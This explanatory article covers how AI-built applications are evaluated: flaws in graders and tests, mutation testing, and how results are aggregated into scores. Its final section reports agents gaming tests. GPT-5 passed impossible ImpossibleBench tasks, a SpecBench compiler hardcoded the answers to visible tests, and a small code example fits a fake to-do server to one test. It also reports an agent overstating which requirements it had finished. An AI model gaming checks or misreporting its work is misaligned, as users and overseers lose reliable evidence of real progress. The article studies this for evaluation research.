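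Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues report in *WebDev Arena* that users rejected both applications in 18 percent of votes, often because libraries were missing or the code didn't compile. Voters therefore do penalize obvious failures. But when the team compared models by type of request, it counted every tie as half a win. If that included ties in which both applications were bad, two models that produced nothing usable received the same credit as two that produced excellent work.

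Voters can miss less obvious failures. Suppose one to-do application looks attractive but loses its items when the user reloads the page, while a plainer one saves them. A user who adds two items and votes based on the design will choose the broken application, since nothing tells the user to reload. The median request was only 11 tokens, or roughly eight words, so voters also have no list of requirements to check against.

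The applications were also limited, because the model had to put all its code into a single file for a web page and the site didn't support separate server frameworks. The second most common request was for a clone of WhatsApp, which could look like a chat program but could hardly deliver messages between two people's phones. Voters presumably judged it by how it looked and perhaps by whether a message appeared after they pressed "Send".

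Many votes concerned the same few requests, because users clicked the examples on the start page. Removing duplicates reduced 103,096 votes to 61,473. The ranking hardly changed, so the repetition doesn't seem to have distorted it much. However, the votes provide less evidence about unusual applications than one would expect from their number.

Votes are still useful for qualities that are hard to write tests for, such as whether a page is pleasant to use or its buttons are where people look for them. Neither affects an application's score on Vibe Code Bench unless the browser agent gets lost. For the fifth most common request in WebDev Arena, "Design a modern Twitter profile layout", a vote may be the best evaluation, since little on such a page could fail to work.

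## Whether the tests and graders are right

A test can fail a working application (a false failure) or pass a broken one (a false pass). Evaluators have to check for both, because a stricter test usually produces fewer false passes but more false failures.

### Why broken applications pass

Many false passes happen because no test step checks the broken part. Suppose the shop with the order service gets a web page, and a test clicks "Cancel order" and looks for the message "Order cancelled". The test passes even if the customer never gets a refund, because it doesn't check for one.

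An assertion also needs an input that can reveal the fault. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of relu, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. A test that uses only negative numbers would also pass a program that always returns zero.

Leftover data can hide faults too. If an earlier test added "buy milk" to the to-do list and nobody cleared the database, the next test will find the item even if the "Add" button has stopped working.

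A browser agent can also pass features that are broken. If the "Add" button does nothing, the agent might press Enter instead, see the item appear and mark the step as passed. It might also notice a wrong total in the shop and assume the difference is a delivery charge.

### Why working applications fail

A working application may fail because the test expects something the specification doesn't mention. For example, the specification might say only that users can delete items, while the test looks for the deleted item on a "Trash" page. Vals AI, the company behind Vibe Code Bench, says that independent developers should be able to pass all the tests by following the specification. To get close to this, two product managers checked line by line that the specifications covered everything the tests looked for. A language model then searched for remaining mismatches, steps that are impossible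 in a browser, and tests that interfere with each other, and people fixed what it found. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that leaderboards should publish any hidden requirements that their tests assume.

Timing causes other false failures. This Playwright script checks the list immediately after the click:

```python
page.get_by_role("button", name="Add").click()
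assert page.get_by_text("buy milk").is_visible()
```

If the server takes half a second to save the item, the script fails. On a faster machine it may pass, so the result can change from run to run. Playwright's `expect(...).to_be_visible()` avoids the problem by checking repeatedly for a few seconds. But it still has a fixed time limit, so an application that responds more slowly than that counts as broken.

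Leftover data can cause this error as well, as when earlier tests have used up the shop's stock of mugs.

A browser agent may miss an item below the visible part of the page, or fail to recognise a plus sign as the "Add" button. It may also run out of time. In Vibe Code Bench, a workflow counts as failed if the evaluator stops without returning a complete result, even if the application worked correctly.

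### Comparing automated evaluators with people

Tran and colleagues tested how well automated evaluators agree with people and with each other. They took six tasks from Vibe Code Bench and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each build an application for every task. The 18 applications had 1,401 substeps in total. Four models evaluated every application through the same browser software.

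Two of three human reviewers also tried each application by hand. After practising on one example, they followed the same steps, using a shared set of instructions. They could use only the application, not its code or the browser's console, and didn't know which model had built it.

For each pair of evaluators, the researchers calculated the share of substeps on which both gave the same verdict, pass or fail.

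| Evaluator | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | All reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 86.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% | 86.7% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | 33.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% |

The human reviewers agreed with each other on 88.6 to 93.6 percent of the substeps, so Claude Sonnet 4.5, the benchmark's regular evaluator, came fairly close to a human reviewer. The two Claude models and Gemini agreed with each other on 86.4 to 87.8 percent, but GPT-5.2 agreed with them on only 33.1 to 38.8 percent. Of all pairs, GPT-5.2 and Reviewer C agreed least, at 31.8 percent, and Reviewers A and B agreed most, at 93.6 percent.

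Small differences between the reviewers mean little because each pair saw different applications. Nobody decided who was right when two reviewers disagreed, so the figures measure agreement rather than accuracy.

GPT-5.2 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 36 percent of substeps, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. GPT-5.2 could have failed nearly everything or passed nearly everything, but the first seems more likely. In a separate experiment with six specifications and the same three builders, Sonnet passed about 45 percent of workflows on average. A workflow passes only if at least 90 percent of its substeps do, so Sonnet must have passed roughly 40 percent of all substeps or more. If the applications in the two experiments were similar, an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with Sonnet on at least that share of substeps, which is more than GPT-5.2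 did.

GPT-5.2 also cost 9.3 cents per workflow, about a sixteenth of what Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost. It may have stopped early and marked the remaining steps as failed.

### What a bad evaluator does to a ranking

An evaluator's errors don't necessarily change which model comes first. Let t be the share of a model's workflows that really work, f the share of working workflows that the evaluator fails, and p the share of broken ones that it passes. The measured score is then

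score = t(1 − f) + (1 − t)p

Suppose 60 percent of model A's workflows work and 50 percent of model B's do. For both models, the evaluator fails 10 percent of working workflows (f = 0.10) and passes 5 percent of broken ones (p = 0.05). A scores 56 percent and B scores 47.5 percent. Both scores are too low, and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 8.5, but the order is right. In general, when f and p are the same for both models, the measured gap is the true gap times 1 − f − p. If the evaluator fails almost everything, f is close to 1 and p is close to 0, so all models score near zero and chance largely decides their order.

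The order can also reverse if the evaluator makes more errors on one model's applications. Suppose A tends to label buttons with icons instead of words, and the evaluator often doesn't recognise these buttons. If f rises to 0.30 for A only, A scores 44 percent and falls behind B.

The agreement rates in the table combine applications from all three builders, so they can't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes more errors on some models' applications than on others'. Sonnet might favour the four Claude models among the 16 in the ranking. Calculating its agreement with the human reviewers separately for each builder would help show whether it does. Scores from two different evaluators are comparable only if someone has run both evaluators on the same applications.

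### Grading in ViBench 2.0

ViBench 2.0 needs an especially accurate grader, because one wrongly failed test plan makes an entire product fail. The three strongest models passed up to 98 percent of its test plans, according to Catasta. At 98 percent, a grader that wrongly failed one percent of the plans would cause about half of the recorded failures. Catasta reports validating the grading protocol to keep the strict score reliable.

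One way to check a grader is to measure how often it agrees with people, as in the Vibe Code Bench study. But agreement is easier to reach when most steps pass. If 95 percent of steps work, an evaluator that passes every step agrees with a careful person 95 percent of the time. Reporting agreement separately for the steps people passed and the steps they failed is therefore more informative.

Agreement on single steps also doesn't apply directly to ViBench 2.0, which counts whole test plans. One misjudged step can change the result of a plan with several steps.

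### Planting faults in a working application

Mutation testing can measure false passes without human reviewers. If the evaluator plants a fault in a working application, at least one test should fail.

Take the shop again. A customer with a 10 percent voucher orders two mugs at 8.50 euros each, so the correct total is 17.00 × 0.9 = 15.30 euros. The evaluator changes the calculation so that the shop applies the discount twice:

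```python
total = subtotal * (1 - discount)                    # correct
total = subtotal * (1 - discount) * (1 - discount)   # planted fault
```

The customer now pays 13.77 euros. Whether a test detects this depends on what it checks:

| Test | Result with the planted fault |
|---|---|
| An order with a voucher returns status 201 | passes |
| An order without a voucher costs 17.00 | passes |
| The voucher reduces the total to less than 17.00 | passes |
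| An order with the voucher costs 15.30 | fails, as it should |

A suite with only the first three tests would pass a generated shop that undercharges its customers. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that a suite detects, and it should leave out changes that make no difference to the user. For example, applying the discount to each mug before adding the prices also gives 15.30, so the tests should pass.

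To plant faults in a generated application, the evaluator first needs a working version. Repeating browser tests for every fault is also expensive. Vibe Code Bench's published scores use about nine workflows per application. Each workflow costs $1.48 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so rerunning them all for one fault costs about $14. Running only the workflows that should detect the fault is cheaper, but a wider run can reveal tests that fail for unrelated reasons.

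Planted faults should also resemble the mistakes that models make. Missing features caused almost half of the classified failures in Vibe Code Bench, so an evaluator might plant one fault that changes the voucher feature's arithmetic and another that removes the feature entirely.

### Detecting a fault for the right reason

A test can detect a planted fault by accident. Suppose a test is meant to check that the order page shows the delivery address, but it compares the entire page with a saved copy. It will fail when a planted fault makes the discount wrong, which raises the mutation score. It will also fail on a correct application that words a heading differently.

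*RESTestBench* (Kogler, Dornauer and colleagues, April 2026) measures how well language models write tests for HTTP services. It uses three open-source services with 49 endpoints in total: a to-do application, a blogging service and a template for applications with user accounts. The researchers wrote 106 requirements and planted 228 faults by hand, tying each fault to a requirement, with about two faults per requirement. A model gets one requirement and the service's OpenAPI file and writes one test. The benchmark judges that test by the faults that break its requirement, so a test for delivery addresses would get no credit for detecting a wrong discount.

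Each requirement has a vague and a precise version. For the shop, the vague version might be "A voucher reduces the price of an order". The precise version would list the requests to send, the price, the voucher and the expected total of 15.30. The researchers wrote a reference test for each requirement and confirmed that it passes on the original service.

They compared two ways of having a model write tests. In one, the model works from the text alone. In the other, it can send requests to the running service and revise its test after seeing the responses. The service was sometimes correct and sometimes already contained a planted fault.

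The models wrote considerably less effective tests after trying out a faulty service, especially when the requirement was vague. In some cases this cancelled out the benefit of trying out the service. The models were probably treating faulty behaviour as correct. For example, if a model knows only that a voucher "reduces" the price and sees the faulty shop charge 13.77, it may write 13.77 into its test as the correct answer. When the requirements were detailed, the models didn't need to see the service's behaviour.

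A model that writes tests for its own application runs the same risk.

RESTestBench has a similar weakness in its requirements. The services had no complete requirements documents, so the researchers derived the requirements from existing tests and source code. If a service contained a mistake they didn't notice, the mistake may have become a requirement.

### Changing things that should not matter

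An evaluator can look for false failures by changing a working application in ways that users would accept, then checking that all the tests still pass. The Agents on Rails team does this with user interfaces. The Rails Foundation runs the project and commissioned Evil Martians, the software consultancy where Dementyev and Turner work, to build its tasks and testing tools.

On the to-do page, for instance, an evaluator could change "Add" to "Save", move the form into a pop-up window, or put new items at the top of the list instead of the bottom. If the specification allows the change but a test fails, the test depends on a detail that the specification left open. If the specification asks for the newest items last, putting them at the top is a fault and the test should fail.

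Changes like these can't reveal false passes, because an evaluator that passes everything would get a perfect score on them. They are therefore useful only alongside planted faults. They also cover only the designs that somebody thought of, and the next model may produce a different one.

### Rebuilding the tests of ProgramBench

In ProgramBench, models rebuild command-line programs. Each test had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy, but Vetto, a separate group from the benchmark's creators, audited the released tasks and still found problems. In August 2026, Vetto published *ProgramBench Vetted*, with 50 tasks made by a revised process. It sees such tasks as useful for training models as well as testing them. Bad tests would do more harm in training, because a model could learn to satisfy them.

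In the original process, one agent explored each program and wrote its tests. Vetto uses five models in up to 15 separate attempts per program, which should cover behaviour that a single agent would miss. An automatic check then removes tests whose results vary between runs.

Agents working separately often test the same thing, so Vetto also removes duplicate tests. Duplicates can badly distort the share of tests passed. If 300 of a program's 500 tests check slightly different versions of its help text, a rebuilt program that does little except print help would pass 60 percent of the tests. Duplicates don't affect the strict score, which requires every test to pass.

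Other agents act as judges that inspect the program, its surroundings and the tests. When a judge finds a problem that seems fixable, a repair agent changes the task and the judge inspects it again. If repeated repairs fail, a person inspects the task and repairs or rejects it. People also make the final decision on which tasks to accept.

These steps address more problems than the original two controls, but they rely heavily on language models. If the test writers and the judges misread a program's documentation in the same way, an unfair test might go unnoticed until a person looks at it.

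### How large the errors can be

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found that errors in task setup or scoring can make performance estimates wrong by up to 100 percent in relative terms. Seven of the ten had problems with outcome validity, which means that the checks give a positive result exactly when the agent has completed the task. Seven had problems with task validity, which means that an agent can complete the task exactly when it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

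The clearest example is τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests, such as changing a flight. The airline's rules forbid some requests, and in those cases the agent should leave the booking alone. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that only returned empty responses. Because it left every booking alone, it scored 38 percent, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o. That entire score was error, since none of it came from understanding the rules.

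Most errors were smaller. KernelBench, which asks models to write fast programs for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random inputs covered too few cases. WebArena, a benchmark for using websites, overstated performance by 5.2 percent because its text comparison was faulty. Errors can also lower scores. An earlier analysis found that WebArena's websites limited the number of requests, which stopped some agents from finishing their tasks.

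The ten benchmarks are not a random sample, and most don't involve building applications. The 100 percent figure is the worst case, not a typical error. But the same faults could easily occur in tests of generated applications. For example, a test that checks that Ben can't see Ana's order will pass if the server answers every request with a 404.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and applied it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark still in development. This reduced the benchmark's overestimate by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

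### Controls an evaluator can run

Before testing any generated applications, an evaluator can run the suite on an application known to work. Every failure then points to a fault in the suite or its setup. Two working applications by different developers are better, because the tests may have been fitted to the first one's design. If both developers saw only the specification, this also checks whether the specification contains everything the tests require.

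Evaluators should also run the suite on a trivial application. A page that has the right headings and buttons but saves nothing is more revealing than an empty page. Some tests may pass for good reasons, such as one that checks the page title. If many others pass, the suite mostly measures appearance.

Deliberately planting faults in the software shows which mistakes between these two extremes the test suite misses. This is most useful for the functions that matter most to customers, such as payments, access rights and saved data.

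Grading the same application several times reveals unstable tests. Tran and colleagues compared the variation from repeated grading with the variation from repeated builds. Grading accounted for about 8 percent of the combined variation for applications by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, but 26.5 percent for those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Repeated grading doesn't reveal an error that the evaluator makes every time. If no model ever passes a task, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends suspecting the task or the grader before concluding that the models are incapable.

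Some errors become visible only when people review a sample of the results. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of changes to existing projects, are broken, based on work by human annotators and supervised agents. A benchmark may need repeated reviews. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how the developers of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, revised their tasks after an audit and now check them continuously.

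Reviewers should sample passes and failures separately, since a sample of failures can't contain a false pass. The samples also have to be fairly large. Suppose a person checks 100 randomly chosen workflows that the evaluator passed and finds no mistakes. If 3 percent of all passes were false, the chance of finding none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The review makes a false-pass rate above 3 percent unlikely, but a rate of 1 or 2 percent is still quite possible.

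## How test results are combined into one score

The rule evaluators use to combine hundreds of verdicts into one score can change which system looks best, even if every verdict is right. The table below applies five rules to the Mono2Sls results, for which Chen and colleagues had several systems move six applications to AWS and ran 121 end-to-end tests on the migrated applications.

| Rule | Mono2Sls, Sonnet | Claude Code | Cursor |
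|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tests passed | 66.1% | 61.2% | 53.7% |
| Average of the six applications' pass rates | 68.1% | 62.1% | 55.2% |
| Applications that passed at least 80% of their tests | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Applications that passed at least 90% | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Applications that passed every test | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Mono2Sls comes first on both averages and last when an application must pass every test. One reason is that its bookstore passed 15 of 16 tests, which adds almost as much to an average as a perfect application would but nothing to the strict count. A difference of one application in six means little, and Claude Code and Cursor had expert help with deployment, so the table is no basis for choosing between the systems.

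### Pooled and per-application averages

The first two rows of the table are the micro and macro averages. If application i passes pᵢ of its tᵢ tests and there are n applications, then

micro = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / (t₁ + … + tₙ)

macro = (p₁/t₁ + … + pₙ/tₙ) / n

The micro average pools all the tests, so an application with more tests counts more. In Mono2Sls, the e-commerce backend has 29 tests and the shopping cart has 15, so the backend counts almost twice as much. The macro average gives both the same weight. For the systems in this study, the two averages are never more than 2.2 points apart, because the test suites are similar in size.

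The micro and macro averages can be much further apart. In RepoGenesis, one service has two tests and another has 69. A model that passed both tests for the first service and none for the second would have a micro average of 2/71, or 2.8 percent, and a macro average of 50 percent across the two services.

The macro average is closer to what a customer wants to know, because people order applications rather than tests. However, it is sensitive to errors in small test suites. If a service has only two tests and one is wrong, the service's score changes by 50 points. The micro average is more stable, but it gives the most weight to whichever application the evaluators happened to write the most tests for.

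### Applications that never started

Both averages need a result for every application, and an application that did not deploy has none. Chen and colleagues left such applications out. The single agent with DeepSeek deployed three applications and passed 19 of their 55 tests, which gives the published 34.5 percent. The three that failed to deploy have another 66 tests, and counting those as failed gives 19 of 121, or 15.7 percent.

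The two figures answer different questions. The 34.5 percent tells a developer how well the applications worked once they were running. The 15.7 percent tells a customer how much of the required behaviour the system delivered without anyone repairing its output. They are related by a simple product:

(55/121) × (19/55) = 19/121

The first factor is the share of tests that belong to deployed applications, and the second is the pass rate on those tests. If that pass rate is low, fixing deployment alone would not raise the score much.

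The choice also affects the ranking. With Sonnet, the single agent passed 21 of 61 tests (34.4 percent), 0.1 percentage points behind the DeepSeek version. Over all 121 tests, it passed 17.4 percent, 1.7 points ahead of the DeepSeek version.

A system can score higher by failing to deploy an application if the score leaves out failed deployments. Mono2Sls with Sonnet passed 5 of the shopping cart's 15 tests. If the cart had not deployed, the system's published pass rate would have risen from 66.1 to 70.8 percent. With all 121 tests counted, it would have fallen to 62.0 percent.

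At least two of Claude Code's applications would not have deployed without expert repairs. The study doesn't identify them, but counting two applications as failures would lower Claude Code's score from 61.2 percent to between 26.4 and 52.9 percent, depending on which two. For a customer without an expert, that range is the fairer comparison with Mono2Sls.

### Passing at 90 percent

Some evaluators first turn a group of results into a single pass or fail. In Vibe Code Bench, Tran and colleagues count a workflow as passed if at least 90 percent of its substeps pass. This threshold allows for an occasional error by the browser agent or a trivial fault in the application.

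The threshold is less even than it looks, because substeps come in whole numbers. A workflow with ten substeps can have one failure. A workflow with nine can't have any, since 8 of 9 is only 88.9 percent. Suppose each substep passes with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The nine-step workflow then passes 63 percent of the time (0.95⁹), and the ten-step workflow passes 91 percent of the time:

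0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 0.91

Adding a step makes this workflow much easier to pass. Workflows average about 10.5 substeps, so many are probably close to this boundary.

The threshold also gives every substep equal weight. In a ten-step workflow for the shop, a customer might log in, find a mug, enter an address and pay. If only the payment fails, the workflow still passes.

### From test plans to whole products

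ViBench 2.0 requires a finished product to pass every test plan. The three strongest models passed up to 98 percent of the plans, but Catasta found that they delivered a fully working product in at most 65 percent of builds. No open-weight model delivered a fully working product.

A gap of this kind is mostly arithmetic. If a product has 32 plans, the average in ViBench 2.0, and each passes with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others, the probability that all 32 pass is

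0.98³² = 0.52

By this estimate, only 52 percent of builds would be complete, so 65 percent is better than expected. The likely reason is that failures cluster. If a product's login is broken, several plans fail at once, but only one build is lost. Consider 100 builds with 32 plans each. That makes 3,200 results, and a 98 percent pass rate leaves 64 failures. The number of working products depends on how those failures are distributed:

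| Distribution of the 64 failures | Builds with a failure | Fully working builds |
|---|---|---|
| One per faulty build | 64 | 36% |
| Independent | about 48 | 52% |
| An average of 1.8 per faulty build | 35 | 65% |
| Eight per faulty build | 8 | 92% |
| All 32 plans fail in each faulty build | 2 | 98% |

The same pass rate on plans can therefore occur when anywhere from 36 to 98 percent of products work, so an evaluator has to count the complete products to find the actual share.

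The 98 and 65 percent may also come from different models, because each is the highest of three results. For example, one model might pass 98 percent of plans and complete 60 percent of its products, while another passes 97 percent and completes 65 percent. The second model would have 96 failures in 35 faulty builds, or about 2.7 per build, so its failures would be more clustered than those in the table. The two maxima therefore don't show how strongly any one model's failures cluster.

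The same calculation can be applied to one model family's rise from 3 to 53 percent complete builds. If failures were independent and each product had 32 plans, the pass rate per plan would have risen only from about 90 to 98 percent, but the share of failed plans would have fallen by about four-fifths, from 10 to 2 percent.

### What grader errors do to a strict score

A grader's mistakes compound in the same way. If a grader wrongly fails a random 1 percent of working plans, a perfect product with 32 plans passes with probability 0.99³² = 0.725, so the grader fails about 27 percent of perfect products. If the grader also never passed a broken plan, a measured score of 65 percent would mean that about 90 percent of the products really worked.

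The measured score also limits how high the grader's false-failure rate can be. At a rate of 1.5 percent, even a flawless model would average only about 62 percent, so a score of 65 percent suggests a lower rate, at least if the errors are independent.

*ViBench: A Benchmark on Vibe Coding*, which describes Replit's first benchmark of this kind, reports that its automatic evaluator agreed with human experts on 99 percent of 1,082 test steps. If a plan had five steps and every disagreement were a random false failure, the evaluator would fail about 5 percent of working plans and 80 percent of perfect products. If the grader for ViBench 2.0 is similar, the real effect must be smaller, because no model could have scored 65 percent if 80 percent of perfect products failed. Some of the disagreements were probably false passes, and others may have been concentrated in a few applications.

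Evaluators can reduce random errors by running a failed plan again and counting it as failed only if it fails twice. A false-failure rate of 1 percent would then drop to 0.01 percent, and the grader would fail only about 0.3 percent of perfect products. But an application with an intermittent fault could also pass on the second run.

### Many tests passed, few assignments finished

The gap between parts and wholes is much wider when the work is less clearly specified. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested eleven models on 101 development assignments, each in a different real project. The agent starts with a brief handoff note and has to collect the requirements from 26 simulated colleagues and from workplace records, some of which conflict, before changing the code. Hidden tests check the result.

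The two leading models in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) passed about 63 percent of the target tests, which fail on the old code and should pass on the new, but completed fewer than 8 percent of the assignments. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9 percent of the target tests and completed 8 assignments, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8 percent and completed 7. These differences are too small to mean much. An assignment counts only if all its tests pass, and the reference solutions add an average of almost 3,000 lines in 60 files, so a model can easily leave something out.

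The simulated colleagues, who are played by a language model, don't seem to be the reason models fail to complete assignments. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and a weaker model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start, their pass rates on the target tests rose by about 16 points, but neither completed any more assignments.

Independent failures would not produce this result. At a pass rate of 63 percent, a completion rate of 8 percent would fit assignments with five or six independent requirements each. Raising the pass rate to 79 percent should then have raised completion to about 28 percent. Completion stayed below that, so the additional passes must have gone mostly to assignments that still failed another requirement. In a related finding, Cornelißen reports that Claude Opus 5.5 knew the requirement in 56 percent of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to one.

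The agent's own report is a poor substitute for the tests because it can overstate how much of the work is finished. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them (31 percent) failed their tests.

Payment code shows a similar gap. *Stripe evals* (Prasad, Mak and Kurse, 2026) measured how well coding agents connect software to Stripe, where good code must also handle failed payments and changed subscriptions. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the average score was 78.1 percent, but only 29.4 percent of runs passed every required check.

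### Features as a middle unit

In *NL2Repo-Pro*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that neither measure is satisfactory for a very large program, because a single verdict on the whole task doesn't show how much of the program works, and a test pass rate can overstate it. Their benchmark has 150 tasks based on real libraries in five programming languages, with a median of 74,000 lines of code. The agent has to build each library from scratch, without network access or the original code. It gets an overview that arranges the features in layers by their dependencies, and a separate specification for each feature.

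A pass rate can overstate progress when some features have many more tests than others. Suppose a calendar library has 1,000 tests, of which 800 check date formats and the other 200 check time zones, repeating events, reminders and invitations. A model that gets only the date formats right passes 80 percent of the tests but has built only one of the five features. If the score were instead the share of features that pass all their tests, it would be 20 percent.

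Dependencies between features complicate this count. If repeating events need time zones, a fault in the time zones makes both features fail, even if the code for repeating events is correct. Counting two failures is reasonable for a user, who can't use either feature, but it exaggerates the work left for a developer. If the dependencies are written down, an evaluator can start with the most basic feature that failed.

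### Succeeding every time

The scores so far combine results within one attempt or across different applications. Scores can also combine repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it rises with k. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) instead uses pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which falls as k grows.

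If c of n attempts succeed, the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n will all be successes is C(c, k) / C(n, k). In the earlier example, where two of five to-do services passed, the chance that two attempts both succeed is C(2, 2) / C(5, 2) = 1/10, or 0.1. Pass@2 for the same five programs was 0.7 because it measures the chance that at least one of the two succeeds.

Pass@k suits users who can pick out a working version from k attempts, such as a company with a complete test suite for a migration. Pass@1 suits a user who wants a single application and can't check the result. If that user will rely on the model repeatedly, the probability that all attempts succeed is a better guide.

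Khanal and colleagues cite an older result from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of single attempts at retail tasks, but its probability of succeeding eight times in a row on the same task was 25 percent. If every task had been equally hard, that probability would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2 percent. It was higher because the model solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

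This also limits what pass^k can predict. The 25 percent applies to one task repeated eight times. For eight different tasks drawn at random, the chance that all of them succeed is about 2 percent. A customer who asks for eight unrelated features is closer to this second case.

ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test for agents, requires even more consistency. It checks the records an agent leaves behind and whether the agent can succeed twenty times in a row (Kundu, 2026, *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*). If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time has only a 36 percent chance of twenty straight successes. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a success rate of about 99.5 percent.

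### Partial credit or strict scoring

The main argument for partial credit is that strict scoring discards information. Khanal and colleagues compare an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks with one that completes only one. The first is clearly better, but both score zero under strict scoring. Weak models are especially hard to tell apart this way. If each product has 32 independent plans, a model that passes 70 percent of plans and one that passes 85 percent would both complete fewer than 1 percent of their products. The open-weight models in ViBench 2.0 may differ this much and still have the same strict scores.

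Partial credit also makes better use of a small benchmark. One build of each of 17 products gives only 17 strict results, and a score of 65 percent would have a standard error of about 12 points. Partial credit is also more useful for training, because the score rises with each repaired fault instead of staying at zero for a long time. Vetto recommends its rebuilt ProgramBench tasks for training because their many tests reward each piece of correct behaviour.

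Partial credit depends on how evaluators divide the work. In one of Khanal and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to fix a program that sends too many database queries. The agent earns 0.25 for identifying the cause, 0.35 for reducing the queries, and 0.20 each for preserving the data and passing the supplied tests. An agent that finds the cause and changes nothing gets a quarter of the credit, although the program is as slow as before. Another evaluator could reasonably give that agent no credit.

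Strict scoring requires no weights, and it reflects the situation of a customer who can't program, and so can't repair the last two percent of a product and may not know which part is broken. However, a misspelled heading can count as much as a double charge if both are tested. The result also depends on the number of tests, because a product with 60 test plans has more ways to fail than one with 15.

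Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) combines the two approaches for changes to existing software. Each solution gets a weighted score on a list of criteria, but it gets zero if it fails any criterion marked as blocking. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent. For the shop, an evaluator might require correct charges and private orders as blocking criteria, and give partial credit for the search function and the layout. Someone still has to decide which criteria are blocking, and a customer whose business depends on the search function would include it.

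## Agents that pass the tests without doing the task

Every scoring rule treats a passed test as evidence that the software works. That evidence is weaker if the agent can see the tests while it writes the code. Suppose an agent knows that a test adds "buy milk" to the to-do list and then expects `GET /todos` to return it. This code passes:

```python
@app.post("/todos")
def create():
    return {"text": "buy milk"}, 201

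@app.get("/todos")
def show():
    return ["buy milk"]
```

An agent that hadn't seen the test could hardly have guessed the item, so a pass would have been good evidence that the service stores what users add.

A model whose training data included the tests or a solution may pass by recalling them, and its score then overstates how well it would do on a new task. An agent that can get the original program can pass even more easily by submitting a copy, which passes any test that compares the submission with the original.

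### Misreading, fitting and evasion

An agent can pass the tests without doing the task and still be honest. For example, it may misread "keeps a to-do list" as keeping the list only until the next restart, and its code may pass because no test restarts the service. The code above works only for the visible test. In evasion, the agent knows what the task requires and deliberately gets around it, such as by interfering with the grading or using forbidden material. A clearer description would prevent the misreading, and a test with a different item would expose the fitted code, but evasion may leave every test result looking normal.

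A finished program rarely shows what the agent intended. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) therefore alters the tests of SWE-bench and of a set of small programming problems to contradict the task description, so an agent that follows the description cannot pass. It tells the agents to follow the description and counts every pass as a violation. In one version, the tests require two incompatible results, so no correct program can pass. GPT-5 still passed 54 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in this version.

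The behaviour of these 2025 models depended heavily on the instructions. On the small problems, GPT-5's violation rate fell from 92 to 1 percent when the prompt told it to stop and report faulty tests. On SWE-bench, an option to end the task and call for a person lowered its rate from 54 to 9 percent, though the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Many of GPT-5's violations seem to have happened because it had no accepted way to report that a task was impossible.

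### Visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far visible tests can mislead. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent gets a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. The researchers then run an average of 93 held-out tests, which combine the same features, and measure the gap between the two pass rates.

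For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join tables, group rows and filter groups. One generated database passed all of them but only 35 percent of the held-out tests. The agent had written separate code for each command, and a query that combined several commands failed because the parts didn't share information about the tables.

The most extreme case was a C compiler that passed 97 percent of its visible tests and none of the held-out ones. It looked up stored answers for the visible test programs instead of compiling them. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The software that managed the run kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

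Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap (the level that one run in ten exceeds) rose by about 27 points. But length explains only a small part of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means raising a score without achieving what the score should measure. The term is too broad, because the held-out tests are harder and an honest programmer's ordinary bugs would also produce a gap. The researchers' own inspection found that deliberate exploits were rare. They also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without access to SpecBench's tests. It passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones, mainly because it accepts invalid C programs. Its developers had relied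 on a test suite that contains only valid programs, so incomplete testing can explain the gap without any cheating.

### Migrations that the old program would pass

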